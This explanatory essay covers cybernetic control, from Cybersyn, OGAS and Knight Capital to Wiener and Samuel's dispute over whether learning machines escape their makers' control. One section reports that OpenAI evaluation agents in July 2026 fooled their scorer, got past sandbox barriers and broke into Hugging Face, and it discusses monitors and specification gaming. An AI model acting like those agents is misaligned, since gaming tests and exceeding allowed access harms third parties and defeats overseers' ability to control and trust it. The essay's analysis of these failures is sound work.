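Central control may still be possible under the law, but it involves trade-offs. A government that faces more kinds of problems than it can handle might hire more staff and collect more information. It might leave most problems to local people, who have responses of their own, or accept uneven results. Or it might make the country more uniform, so that fewer kinds of problems arise. This last option may look the most attractive to the central government, and it leads towards the society without individual differences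 that Wiener described.

Nobody can count the kinds of disturbance a country faces, because the number depends on how finely one sorts them. The law is therefore more useful to governments as a warning than as a calculation.

Ashby also noticed that a good regulator blocks information about outside disturbances. If an air conditioner works perfectly and the blinds are down, the people in the room cannot tell whether it is hot outside. The family of a skilled provider may live through hard times without realising that anything is wrong. Ashby did not apply this to politics, but it has a political implication. If a central system ran a country well, citizens would see full shops and little sign of the effort behind them, and they would have few chances to learn how to manage without the system.

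### Chile's Project Cybersyn

Stafford Beer, a British management consultant, read Wiener's *Cybernetics* in 1950 while working in the steel industry and made a career of applying it to companies. In July 1971 he received a letter from Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer who held the third-highest post in CORFO, Chile's state development agency. Flores wanted to apply Beer's ideas to a whole economy.

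Salvador Allende's elected socialist government was taking over companies faster than it could learn to manage them. *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation* (Medina, 2006) describes how it had acquired all the major mining firms and 68 other companies by the end of 1971. Workers had seized some factories against Allende's wishes, and fewer than a quarter of the firms the government took over in its first year had been on its list of firms to acquire. The government divided management jobs equally among its coalition parties, whether or not they had enough competent people, and some workers refused to listen to a manager from a rival party.

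Beer's plan relied on Ashby's law, which implied that a ministry trying to follow every detail of every factory would soon be overwhelmed. Each plant would therefore handle its own problems and pass on only those it could not solve. The plan had five levels modelled on the human nervous system, with the plants at the bottom. Beer claimed that the same structure recurs in a firm, an industry and a nation. In November 1971 he explained it to Allende, who had trained as a pathologist and followed the biology easily. Beer had reserved the top level for the president, but when he reached it Allende said, "At last, *el pueblo*" (the people).

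Engineers were to visit each factory, choose the five or so figures that mattered most and set a normal range for each. One was the share of employees absent that day, as a measure of "social unease". The factory would send in its figures by telex, a network of typewriters that exchange messages over telephone lines. A program called Cyberstride would discard the normal figures and test whether an unusual one was a brief fluctuation or the start of a trend.

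If something was wrong, the program would first warn only the factory's manager, who had a fixed time to correct it. Only after that would the warning go to the committee for his industry, and then to CORFO. This period determined how much independence a factory had, and Beer called setting its length "designing freedom". The plan also included a simulator for testing economic policies and an operations room with seven chairs facing one another, surrounded by screens.

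Medina's *Project Cybersyn* shows how little equipment the team had. The national computer centre could spare time on only one of its four mainframes, but the state telecommunications company had 400 telex machines in storage that a previous government had bought and never installed.

Only the telex network came into regular use. A preliminary version of Cyberstride printed its first results in March 1972, but the simulator remained an experiment, and the team finished a prototype of the operations room in late December but never put it into operation. Beer had promised control in real time, but each firm could send data only once a day. More seriously, the warnings did not work as he had planned. Isaquino Benadof, who led the Chilean programmers, recalled that his office sent the day's results to CORFO without notifying the factory managers. Beer's main protection against central control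 was the manager's period of grace, which seems to have been missing in practice.

In October 1972, thousands of truck owners began a national strike meant to stop the economy and prepare the way for a coup. Flores set up an emergency centre and used the telex network to find out which roads were open, where fuel was short and which trucks the government could still use. Beer estimated that the network carried 2,000 messages a day. An energy official credited it with coordinating 200 loyal trucks against 40,000 striking drivers.

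These figures come from people who were proud of their work, and the government also needed to bring three senior officers into the cabinet to end the strike. But the network clearly helped because the people at each end could type whatever the situation required. In Ashby's terms, a roomful of officials with telex machines had far more possible responses than a program monitoring five numbers per factory.

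Flores and Beer drew different conclusions. Flores, whom Allende soon made minister of the economy, came to think that no such system could deal with runaway inflation, falling copper prices, the lack of foreign credit or the threat of violence. The government could see all these problems clearly but had no adequate response. Beer became more ambitious and proposed putting meters in a sample of homes so that viewers could signal pleasure or displeasure while a politician spoke on television. The meters would have let people respond to the government, but not say what they objected to or propose an alternative.

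Beer insisted that Cybersyn would give power to workers. He wanted them to design the models of their own factories, on the ground that nobody knew a plant better, and he planned cheap versions of the operations room with blackboards instead of screens. Large buttons replaced the keyboard so that people who could not type could use the room. (He described this as removing "the girl" between the men and the machinery, which suggests that typists were not among the workers he had in mind.)

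Others thought the Chilean government was building a way to watch people. The Chilean magazine *Ercilla* wrote in January 1973 about Beer's "big brother", and *Qué Pasa* announced that the government was controlling Chileans by computer. In Britain, *New Scientist* and *Science for People* published similar criticism. Beer was dismayed when the repressive governments of Brazil and South Africa invited him to build systems for them as well.

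Medina's evidence supports neither side fully. The project's engineers had instructions to work with workers' committees, but they often talked down to them or dealt only with management, and most workers never learned that Cybersyn existed. One engineer who modelled textile factories wrote that managers accepted the work only as a tool for more effective traditional management, and that it was "not even a halfway revolution". An appliance factory was a partial exception, since its manager said that employees used the figures as a basis for bonuses. However, Cybersyn collected only a handful of daily figures from a factory, with attendance only as a percentage, so it could hardly keep watch on individuals.

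Cybersyn mainly gave officials information sooner. Before it, they had waited about six months for production statistics. After the strike, they received a daily report based on figures a few days old. Beer had warned that the system's tools could become "instruments of oppression" if people took the system apart and used them separately. On 8 September 1973, Allende asked the team to move the operations room into the presidential palace. Three days later the military overthrew him, and the project ended.

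### The Soviet OGAS

The Soviet Union had far more computers than Chile and had planned its economy centrally for decades. In 1962, Viktor Glushkov, a mathematician who directed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kyiv, began working on a national computer network for planning. It later became known as OGAS, the Russian initials for All-State Automated System. The historian Benjamin Peters tells its story in *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016).

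Soviet planners had to match the output of tens of thousands of enterprises to one another's needs, largely on paper, and the paperwork was growing faster than the economy. Glushkov proposed a pyramid of computers linked by telephone lines, so that planners at every level could work from the same figures. One centre in Moscow would connect to as many as 200 regional centres, and these to up to 20,000 terminals in factories and offices. Officials in Moscow would decide who had access, but authorised users could contact one another without asking permission each time. Glushkov also hoped to replace cash with electronic payments, until the head of the Academy of Sciences advised him to leave that out.

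Beer wanted to keep most information away from the centre, while Glushkov wanted much more of it to flow through a single system and relied on computers to handle the volume. Glushkov expected the system to take fifteen years to build and cost at least 20 billion roubles, and he warned that it would be harder than the space and nuclear programmes combined.

The Politburo considered the plan on 1 October 1970. Two of its most powerful members, Leonid Brezhnev and the premier, Alexei Kosygin, were away. Vasily Garbuzov, the finance minister, spoke against the plan. Glushkov recalled that Garbuzov praised a computer he had seen on a poultry farm near Minsk, which switched lights and music on and off to make hens lay more eggs, and suggested starting with similarly simple uses. The Politburo approved more computers and local management systems, but not the national network that was the plan's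 main purpose.

Peters explains the defeat mainly by rivalry between ministries. The Central Statistical Administration competed with Garbuzov's ministry, and whichever ran OGAS would gain power over the other. According to one account Peters reports, Garbuzov had privately told Kosygin that his ministry would obstruct the reform if the statisticians kept control of it. Other officials also had reasons to be wary. Factory managers commonly understated what they could produce to get easier targets, and ministries protected their budgets by controlling their own figures. A common network would have either exposed some of this or spread the false figures faster.

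Nobody built OGAS, so its failure does not settle whether computers could have planned the Soviet economy. But it exposes a weakness in Dubarle's picture, which treated the state as a single player. The Soviet state contained many players, and several of them saw that the machine would change the rules to their disadvantage. During the 1970s the ministries installed their own computer systems, many of which could not exchange data with one another.

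## Why might people be unable to stop a machine they have built?

When Wiener answered Dubarle, he thought a governing machine was far too crude to threaten anyone by itself, but he changed his mind within a few years. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, based on a lecture he gave in December 1959, Wiener (1960) attacked a belief he attributed to the man in the street, that nothing can come out of a machine unless somebody has put it in. People took this to mean that humans can always interfere with a machine. Even if the belief is true, that does not follow, because someone who understands a machine perfectly may still notice a problem too late to stop it, as when a driver sees a wall too late to brake.

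In the 1954 edition of *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener treated Samuel Butler's warnings as figures of speech. In 1960 he complained that the public had "pooh-poohed" the dangers and contradicted Butler. He now thought the catastrophe Butler foresaw, domination by machines, was coming closer as machines became more capable.

One reason for the change was that machines had begun to learn. In 1954 Wiener thought it was too early to design a chess machine that learned from its games. By 1960 IBM had a program that could beat its programmer at checkers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training.

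The change was one of emphasis. Wiener had already warned in the 1954 book that a learning machine need not decide as its owners would, and he had mentioned defiance in an unpublished essay of 1949. But these were brief remarks in works mostly about employers, generals and rulers. The 1960 article hardly mentions such people and concentrates on a machine whose owner means no harm.

### The argument in five steps

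The article wanders through chess, Napoleon and the *Arabian Nights*, but its central argument is fairly compact:

1. A learning machine can arrive at methods that its makers did not foresee.
2. Machines act faster than people can work out what they are doing.
3. To stop or correct a machine, people need information about it as well as a switch, and they need the information in time.
4. People may therefore fail to stop a machine before it does harm, even with the switch in front of them.
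5. Where they cannot step in, they must be sure at the start that the purpose they give the machine is the one they really want.

The evidence for the first step came from games. A simple checkers machine gives fixed numerical weights to things like pieces gained and freedom of movement, and plays the move with the highest total. A learning machine stops from time to time and goes through the record of past games, looking for the weights that best separate the games it won from those it lost. It then plays on with the new weights, which no person chose. Wiener concluded that such machines "most definitely escape" the completely effective control of their makers. (Arthur Samuel, who wrote the IBM program, soon published a rebuttal.)

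Wiener expected game-playing machines to learn not just which move to make but also which strategy to follow and, at a higher level still, how far back in the record of old games to look. With each level that a designer hands over to the machine, he understands less of how it reaches its conclusions.

On the second step, Wiener allowed that people might eventually be able to understand the behaviour of any machine they could make. But they might need years or generations to do so, and the machine would have finished its task long before. He also pointed out that a machine need not be more intelligent than people to act faster than they can. The second step therefore does not depend on the first, and a fast, stupid machine that learns nothing could cause the same trouble.

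Wiener went back to medicine for the third step. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have sound muscles and sound motor nerves, but he gets no information from his muscles and tendons about the position of his body, and without it he cannot stand up. Wiener thought this could disable a person as badly as paralysis. An operator who cannot tell that the machine has gone wrong is in the same position, even if his off switch works.

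AI researchers have since quoted the last step most often. Wiener wrote that people who cannot interfere with a machine had better be sure its purpose is the one they desire and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". This advice applies only when people cannot interfere, so an engineer who can make interference practical has addressed part of the concern.

### Bottles, wars and wishes

Wiener gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. It makes so many bottles that the owner may go bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The machine follows its programme exactly, but the programme does not take into account how many bottles are sold.

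This example illustrates a wrong purpose better than it illustrates excessive speed. Six months gives an owner plenty of time to walk round his warehouse, and he could fix the problem by feeding the sales figures into the programme. The example also shows that a control system can have good feedback about the wrong quantity.

The problem is harder to fix in the military example. Wiener thought people might well use learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Nobody could train such a machine on real wars, because fighting enough of them to learn from would probably wipe out humanity, and weapons would change too much in the meantime for the lessons to hold. It would have to learn from war games, and would therefore learn whatever the rules rewarded. It might adopt a policy that won "a nominal victory on points" while sacrificing everything the country cared about, including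 its survival.

Suppose the designers of a machine that plans war games award 10 points for each enemy base destroyed and take away 5 for each of their own cities lost. A plan that destroys six bases and loses all ten of the country's cities scores 60 − 50 = 10 points, while a plan that keeps the peace scores 0. An officer playing the game would see at once that the scoring was absurd, because he knows what it leaves out. The machine ranks plans by score alone, so it would choose the war, and in a real crisis the officers might not have time to read its plan.

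Wiener found the same pattern in stories about magic. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man uses a talisman to wish for £200. An official from the factory where his son works then tells him that the machinery has killed the young man, and offers £200 in consolation. The father wishes for his son back, and when a ghost knocks at the door, he uses his last wish to send it away. He gets what he asks for every time, but his first wish doesn't specify how the money should arrive, and he never thinks to add that his son must stay alive.

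In the tale of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy enchants a broom to carry water and nearly drowns before his master returns. Wiener used this story to illustrate not knowing when to switch a machine off, but it fits that problem rather poorly, because the boy can see the water rising and does not know the spell that would stop the broom. Wiener added that the boy might have drowned while looking up the spell in his master's library.

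The genie that the fisherman lets out of a bottle fits the pattern least well. It has sworn to kill whoever frees it, so the danger comes from what it wants, and wording a wish carefully would not help as it might with the monkey's paw. In 1954 Wiener separated these dangers, comparing the paw to a machine that cannot learn and takes its orders literally, and the genie to one that can learn and may make decisions its owner would reject. In 1960 he put both under the heading of literal-minded magic, which blurs a useful distinction.

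### The intelligent slave

Wiener had earlier compared automatic machines with slaves because both compete with paid workers. In 1960 he used slavery to make a point about obedience. Masters want a slave to be both intelligent enough to help them and subservient, but Wiener argued that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together." He supposed that many clever Greek philosophers must have dominated the less intelligent Romans who owned them.

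Complete intelligence and complete subservience do not strictly contradict each other, although Wiener wrote that they do not go together. Intelligence is skill at finding means, while subservience concerns whose ends someone serves, so a very clever assistant could sincerely want what his employer wants. Wiener's example was a clever Greek slave with a Roman master, but such a slave had a life and wishes of his own before anyone bought him. A machine need not have purposes that conflict with its owner's, although owners would still have to find out whether it did.

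A weaker version of the paradox survives this objection. Suppose the slave is perfectly loyal and recommends selling the vineyard. The master cannot follow the accounts and has lost money whenever he ignored the slave's advice, so he will probably sell. He still gives the order, but the slave has in effect made the decision, and the master could not tell if the advice were bad. The more useful the slave's intelligence is, the less the master can check it, and the same is true of a machine, even one with no wish to rule anybody.

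### What a delay does to a correction

Wiener held that problems arise whenever two controllers on very different time scales act together, whichever of them is faster. He gave no mathematics for this in the article, but a very small model shows why a delay can turn a sensible correction into a harmful one. Let x be the error, k the strength of the correction and d the delay, measured in steps:

x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t−d)

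Imagine a bather whose shower is running 10 degrees too cold. At every step she turns the tap to remove a fraction k of the error she feels. But the water takes d steps to travel from the tap to her hand, so she is always correcting an old error. If k is 0.8, the error at the tap develops like this (minus signs mean that the water is too hot):

| Step | No delay | Delay of 1 step | Delay of 2 steps |
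|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.1 | −6 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.0 | −7.6 | −6 |
| 6 | 0.0 | 3.3 | −15.6 |
| 8 | 0.0 | 2.9 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 0.0 | −3.8 | 21.5 |

With no delay, she fixes the temperature almost at once. With a delay of one step, she scalds and chills herself several times, but the swings shrink. With a delay of two steps, the swings grow, even though she applies the same rule just as carefully.

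The corrections settle only if k is below 2 with no delay, below 1 with a delay of one step, and below about 0.62 with a delay of two. For a delay of d steps, the limit is 2 sin(π/(4d + 2)), which is only about 0.15 when d is 10. The bather's k of 0.8 therefore works in the first two showers but not in the third, where the delay is two steps.

She could correct more gently. With k at 0.3, the two-step shower never gets more than 2.6 degrees too hot and then settles, though she has to put up with cold water for longer. She could also adjust the tap half as often. The same length of pipe would then count as one step instead of two, so a k of 0.8 would work again, just as it would if she felt each change sooner.

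The model leaves out a great deal, including anticipation. A person who knows her own shower turns the tap a little and waits, and Wiener's wartime predictor likewise tried to deal with a lag by forecasting. But anticipation requires some idea of what the system will do next, which is harder to have when a machine uses unforeseen methods. The model also assumes that the bather knows which way to turn the tap and can undo any error, however large, whereas the owner of the bottle factory could not undo his bankruptcy.

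The model also describes steering, and stopping is simpler because an off switch can't overshoot. But a faulty machine usually keeps adding to the damage while it runs. If it does c units of damage per step and nobody notices for d steps, it will have done c × d units before anyone reaches for the switch. A machine that works a thousand times faster does a thousand times as much harm during the same delay.

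### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 an American stockbroker, Knight Capital, lost more than $460 million through a fault in its own trading software. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, investigated, and the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) gives an unusually full account of people trying to stop a machine. (Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.)

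Knight's system took a customer's order, split it into smaller orders and sent these to the exchanges. In late July a technician installing new software on eight servers missed one, which still held a routine that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The routine had once counted the shares it bought and stopped when the customer's order was complete, but in 2005 Knight had moved the counting function elsewhere without testing the routine again. When the market opened, new orders set off the old routine, and without the count it did not stop when an order was complete.

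The server and those around it made over 4 million trades from 212 small customer orders in about 45 minutes. That is roughly 1,500 trades a second, and it cost the firm an average of about $10 million a minute. Another part of Knight's system had registered that the customers' orders were complete but did not pass this on to the part sending the orders, a failure that closely resembles ataxia as Wiener described it.

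The people at Knight were not much better informed. Senior staff saw large holdings piling up in one account as soon as the market opened, but the account collected trades from several sources, and they could not quickly find out which was responsible. The account had a $2 million limit, but the monitoring screen did not display it, no alarm was attached to it, and the screen fell behind when trading was heavy. The technicians then guessed wrong about the cause and removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly. This started the old routine on those servers as well, which made the problem worse.

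Knight's case supports the second and third steps of Wiener's argument even though the first was absent, since the router learned nothing and found no new strategy. The case also counts against treating the last step as a complete remedy, because Knight had given the router the right purpose, which was to fill the customers' orders and stop.

The timing gives less support to Wiener's point about human slowness, which mattered a great deal only after the market opened at 9:30. From 8:01 that morning, Knight's computers sent staff 97 automatic e-mails that named the old routine in an error message. Knight therefore had almost an hour and a half to find the fault before the faulty trading began, but it had not designed these messages as alerts, and employees did not generally read them.

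The SEC thought ordinary precautions would have helped. A second technician checking the installation could have found the missed server. A control that compared outgoing orders with incoming ones could have caught the error, as could an automatic stop when the firm passed a set limit. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups. It also needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, a decision its staff had to improvise while losses mounted.

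### Nine days in July 2026

The machine in the Knight episode could not learn. In July 2026 a much more capable kind of system escaped its operators' control. OpenAI was using agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, to test how well several of its AI models could exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they communicated with one another, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

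The attack began on 11 July and had largely died down by the end of 13 July. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing that OpenAI's agents were behind it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal alert led the company to start investigating on 19 July, and it connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July, nine days after the attack began. It told the public on 21 July.

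OpenAI had the means to stop its agents throughout, but it began shutting down the tests only on 19 July, after the alert showed that something was wrong. The attack on Hugging Face had faded out several days earlier, apparently because many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, for reasons that outside investigators could not establish. Other agents spent the week before the alert breaking further into OpenAI's own systems.

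The company already had some of the missing information. A team had noticed unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how much those observations mattered. The evaluations resumed a few days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or did not act on. As at Knight, somebody could have known in time, but the information did not reach the people who could have stopped the tests.

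Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had been trying to do. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents communicated and about 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and they turned to ways of fooling the automatic scorer. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

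Earlier reports gave a simpler explanation. Fortune (2026) wrote in late July that the models were looking for answers that would let them pass the test. OpenAI still lists looking up solutions as a main cause, but adds that many agents already had the answers and kept going because they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. The scorer didn't check, so the extra effort gained them nothing.

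This is close to Wiener's war game. The testers wanted to find out what the models could do, but the agents pursued a passing score. In METR's interpretation, this undermined the test, since OpenAI could not have learned anything about the skill it wanted to measure from a score obtained by fooling the scorer.

The monkey's paw is a poorer comparison, because some of the agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their assigned task and joined in anyway. Wording the task better might not have helped much, since getting the agents to act on what people wanted was harder than conveying it. There is also little sign of a revolt. Greenblatt (2026) notes in a shorter post, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive human beings.

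All these statements about motive are inferences from text the agents produced. The investigators had over a thousand very long transcripts and delegated much of the reading to other AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They published on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack. The case fits Wiener's second step well, since the investigators took far longer to understand the agents' actions than the agents took to carry them out.

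### Limits, tests and slower machines

An engineer could reply that people do not have to keep up with a machine if they build something else that can. Nobody has to watch the current in household wiring, because a fuse cuts it off within a fraction of a second, whatever made it rise. An automatic cutoff on Knight's $2 million account would have worked in the same way, without anyone diagnosing the fault, and the firm would have lost a small fraction of what it did.

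Automatic limits are a strong safeguard for machines like Knight Capital's trading system, and Wiener paid them too little attention. They act faster than people, who may also lose the skill to take over a reliable system after monitoring it for months. But a limit protects only what someone thought to measure. Knight capped the price of some of its orders, but not of the 212 that caused the trouble. Choosing a limit is therefore like choosing a machine's purpose on a smaller scale, because people can leave something out in either case.

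A limit is also weaker when the machine can search for ways round it. Knight's router would have stopped at a cap because it was not searching for an alternative. OpenAI's agents did have limits, which were barriers between them and the internet, but they found ways past them while pursuing their scores. Wiener's first step therefore still matters, because although people can lose control of a machine that uses no unforeseen methods, such methods can defeat the devices engineers would otherwise rely on to regain control.

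OpenAI proposes to watch the agents more closely with other software. It wrote in August that it needs safeguards that operate "at the speed of the AI agents themselves". It claims in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that the guardrails it uses in production would have recognised the incident as unsafe. If true, this is encouraging, because it would mean that the company already had adequate tools and had not applied them to its research. But OpenAI was judging its own product after the event, and the outside investigators did not examine its planned remedies. If people cannot follow the agents, they may also have trouble following the software that monitors them, although software that only has to raise an alarm has a simpler task.

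Testing in advance is another precaution. A test in 2005 could have shown that Knight's old routine no longer stopped when it should. But testers of a dangerous machine have to contain it before they know what it is capable of. The July 2026 attack happened during a test that OpenAI was running with reduced safeguards to see what the models could do. In Wiener's nuclear example, nobody can run the full test.

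The remaining option is to run the machine more slowly, which reduces the damage either kind can do while people find out what is happening. This is usually expensive, since a broker that pauses to check each order may lose business to one that does not, and speed is often the reason for installing the machine. OpenAI delayed some of its training after the incident and said it would pace the growth of its models' capabilities when its safeguards required it. Wiener ended his article by doubting that rushing to use every new power is always for the best, but he did not propose a way to slow anyone down.

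A rule that binds every competitor removes some of the disadvantage of being careful. Since July 2011, such a rule had required American brokers to control the risks of automatic trading. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million, the first penalty under the rule. Knight's chief executive had signed the rule's annual certificate in March 2012, believing that the firm complied.

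## Can a machine do what its maker did not put into it?

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote a checkers program to study how machines could learn, and it became Wiener's main evidence about learning machines. The program came to play better than Samuel did, but he maintained that nothing came out of it that somebody had not put in.

### How the program chose a move

Samuel preferred checkers to chess because its simpler rules let him concentrate more on learning. Checkers is still far too large for a machine to examine every line of play. In a July 1959 article in IBM's research journal, he estimated that a complete search would involve about 10⁴⁰ choices. A machine that made three choices every billionth of a second would need 10²¹ centuries to finish.

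The program therefore looked a few moves ahead, working through its own possible moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those replies and so on. It usually looked at least three moves ahead, and further if a capture was pending, up to a limit of 20. Then it scored each position it had reached to estimate how the rest of the game would go.

The program chose its moves on the assumption that the opponent would always make the reply that was worst for the machine, because reaching the highest score would require the opponent's cooperation. If one move allows replies that lead to scores of 9 or −4, and another allows replies that lead to 2 or 1, the program plays the second, because a sensible opponent would answer the first with the reply worth −4.

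The score itself was a weighted sum:

score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + …

Each f compares the two sides on one feature of the board, such as how many kings they have in the centre or how many squares they can move to, and each w is the weight on that feature. Samuel supplied a list of 38 features, and the program used 16 at a time, replacing those that seemed least useful with others from the list. Some resembled ideas that expert players use, and Samuel had come across others more or less by accident. He could not get the program to invent features of its own.

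Samuel did not let the program change one part of the sum, the advantage in pieces, which counted a king as one and a half ordinary men. He regarded it as one of the instructions that defined the machine's task. If he had reversed its sign, the program would have played give-away checkers, where the aim is to lose one's pieces, and learning would only have made it better at losing them.

### How it changed its own weights

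One version of the program learned by rote, storing positions with their scores and looking them up later. With about 53,000 positions on tape, it played good openings and became what Samuel called a rather better-than-average novice. Another version, the one that matters for the argument with Wiener, changed its weights instead.

Improving the weights required a measure of how well the program was playing, and the only one available was the score that Samuel wanted to improve. He relied on the fact that a rough score becomes more reliable when the program looks further ahead. The program scored a position and, on its next turn, compared that score with a new one based on looking ahead from there. If the new score was lower, the old one had probably been too high, so features that had counted in favour of the old position should have less weight, and features that had counted against it should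 have more.

For each feature the program kept a running figure, C, between −1 and 1. It showed how often the feature had pointed in the same direction as the later correction. After each comparison the program updated it:

new C = C + (s − C)/N

Here s is +1 if the feature and the correction agreed and −1 if not. N grows with experience up to a maximum of 256, so a single result gradually counts for less.

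After 42 games in one series, the feature for kings in the centre had a C of 0.40 and a weight of 2¹⁶, or 65,536. The leading feature had a C of 0.45 and a weight of 2¹⁸. Suppose that the program now likes a position partly because its kings hold the centre, but one turn later the new score is lower. The feature pointed up and the correction points down, so s is −1. If N is 32,

new C = 0.40 − 1.40/32 = 0.356

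The weights are powers of two, with exponents roughly proportional to C. If the leading feature's C is unchanged, the new exponent is 18 × 0.356/0.45, or about 14. The weight on kings in the centre falls to 2¹⁴, or 16,384, a quarter of what it was. From the next move on, the program will give up the centre much more readily, although Samuel never told it to.

A rule that reacts this strongly can be unstable. In the first 28 games, at least 20 different features ranked first at some point. An early version also compared a score from the old weights with a score from the new ones. Samuel likened the resulting oscillations to those that a long delay causes in a feedback circuit, the same problem the bather had with her shower.

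Much of the training consisted of games between two copies of the program, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same weights for a whole game. If Alpha won, Beta was given Alpha's weights. Three defeats were taken as a sign that Alpha's adjustments were going wrong, so the program then set Alpha's largest weight to zero to push the adjustments in a new direction.

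### How good it became

Alpha played extremely badly in its first seven games. A few games later, some fairly good amateurs found it "tricky but beatable", and by the end of the 28 games it was described as "a better-than-average player". Samuel concluded that 8 or 10 hours of machine play were enough for a program to become better than the person who wrote it. Wiener's figure of 10 to 20 hours may include more than the games, but his argument doesn't depend on which figure is right.

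In a second series, the program found after 13 or 14 games that many of its features had started with the wrong sign, so it had been treating advantages as handicaps. Samuel had given it the features but did not know their correct signs or weights, so the program learned something about checkers that he could not have told it.

The machine remained weak in endgames. After 28 games it still had not learned to win with two kings against one when the lone king sheltered in a particular corner. Wiener also noticed this weakness, and blamed it on the machine using the same strategy throughout a game, when a nearly empty board calls for a different one.

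The program soon gained a reputation for playing better than it did. University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, which reprints part of a book by the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer, describes its famous victory over Robert Nealey in 1962. IBM billed Nealey as a former champion of Connecticut, a title he did not win until 1966. Both sides made serious mistakes in the game, and Nealey won the rematch with one win and five draws. In 1966 the program lost all eight games it played against the two contenders for the world championship. It could still outplay its author, however, which was enough for Wiener's purposes.

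### Samuel's refutation

*Science* published Samuel's reply on 16 September 1960, four months after Wiener's article. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces its main argument. Samuel wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He held that any intentions a machine seems to have are either the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by rules the programmer specified. To believe otherwise, he said, a person must either believe in magic or believe that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

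Samuel's checkers program shows what a subsidiary intention might be. Given its values for men and kings, it would trade three men for two kings if that improved its position. Samuel did not specify individual trades, but they followed from the rules he wrote.

Samuel's choice between magic and mechanical people is weaker than it looks. Wiener did not appeal to magic, since he described weights and records of past games, much as Samuel did. And if people are mechanical, a chess champion's play follows entirely from her genes, upbringing and teachers, none of which she chose, yet she still finds moves her teachers never thought of. Outside causes therefore do not rule out originality. Samuel needed some other difference between people and machines, and he assumed that people have the right kind of will.

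Philosophers still discuss a version of Wiener's position. *Machine Intentions* presents and then challenges the argument that a machine's agency is at most derived from its designer's, even if the machine sometimes surprises the designer. Much of what Wiener claimed would hold whether or not that argument is right, because the argument allows for machines that surprise their designers.

Samuel's reply is also little help to the owner of Wiener's bottle factory, who is bankrupted by bottles he cannot sell. Because the factory did not malfunction, the unsold bottles must, on Samuel's account, count as a subsidiary intention of the owner's, which may be a fair description.

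IBM had good reason to welcome Samuel's reassurances. When his program appeared on television in 1956, IBM's president, Thomas Watson, had it shown to shareholders and correctly predicted that the stock would rise by 15 points. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a 1960 newspaper headline reporting IBM experts' promise that electronic brains are no threat to man's world. But Samuel seems to have meant what he wrote. According to the abstract of Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, he called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man" and predicted that it would reduce technological unemployment. He still defended much the same view in 1981, long after his retirement from IBM, which is recorded in IEEE Computer Society's *Arthur Lee Samuel*.

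### Wiener in 1952 and Samuel in 1981

Eight years before their dispute, Wiener had held a view close to Samuel's. His 1952 essay "The Future of Automatic Machinery" is much milder than his writings before and after it. He considered the machine far less complex than a human being. He wrote that its dangers were those of "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings", not those of an independent will. He thought the age of the machine might be one of the great periods of human prosperity and culture if people kept their primacy over their means of production.

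Wiener's examples in 1960 do not require an independent will either. The bottle factory has no will, and a machine that wins a war game on points is only following its scoring rules. Samuel was therefore denying something that Wiener's argument did not need, although Wiener had invited the denial by comparing machines to clever slaves and bringing back Butler's prophecy.

Samuel returned to the subject when the mathematician P. R. Masani asked him to comment on the 1952 essay for Wiener's collected works. In a draft of his comments, *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) praised the essay as level-headed but said that Wiener had later developed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". Samuel thought it ironic that Wiener had died too soon to see that his fears were largely unjustified.

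In the same comments, Samuel (1981) concedes that computers had done best at storing and processing information, which Wiener had thought beyond them, while the automatic factory Wiener expected had still not fully arrived. In 1952 Wiener had expected computers to remain severely limited, partly because they needed so much more space than a brain to do comparable work. By 1981 engineers were promising a million circuit elements on a chip one centimetre square. In a passage drafted for Masani, Samuel predicts that computers will move into many of the areas Wiener had ruled out. He adds that he fears Wiener's obsession would have grown if Wiener had foreseen all this.

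These concessions make the word "paranoid" hard to justify. Samuel himself attributed Wiener's calm in 1952 to Wiener's belief that computers would stay simple. If Wiener gave up that belief when machines began to learn, he had an ordinary reason to become less calm. Samuel's better argument was that computers had done a lot of good in the intervening twenty years and shown no sign of taking over. But the learning programs of that period controlled very little, so those years were a weak test of what would happen when such programs controlled more.

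Samuel also complained in his drafts about people who blame the computer for "man's failings". The complaint is odd as a criticism of the 1952 essay, because Wiener himself blamed human stupidity there.

### Three meanings of "put in"

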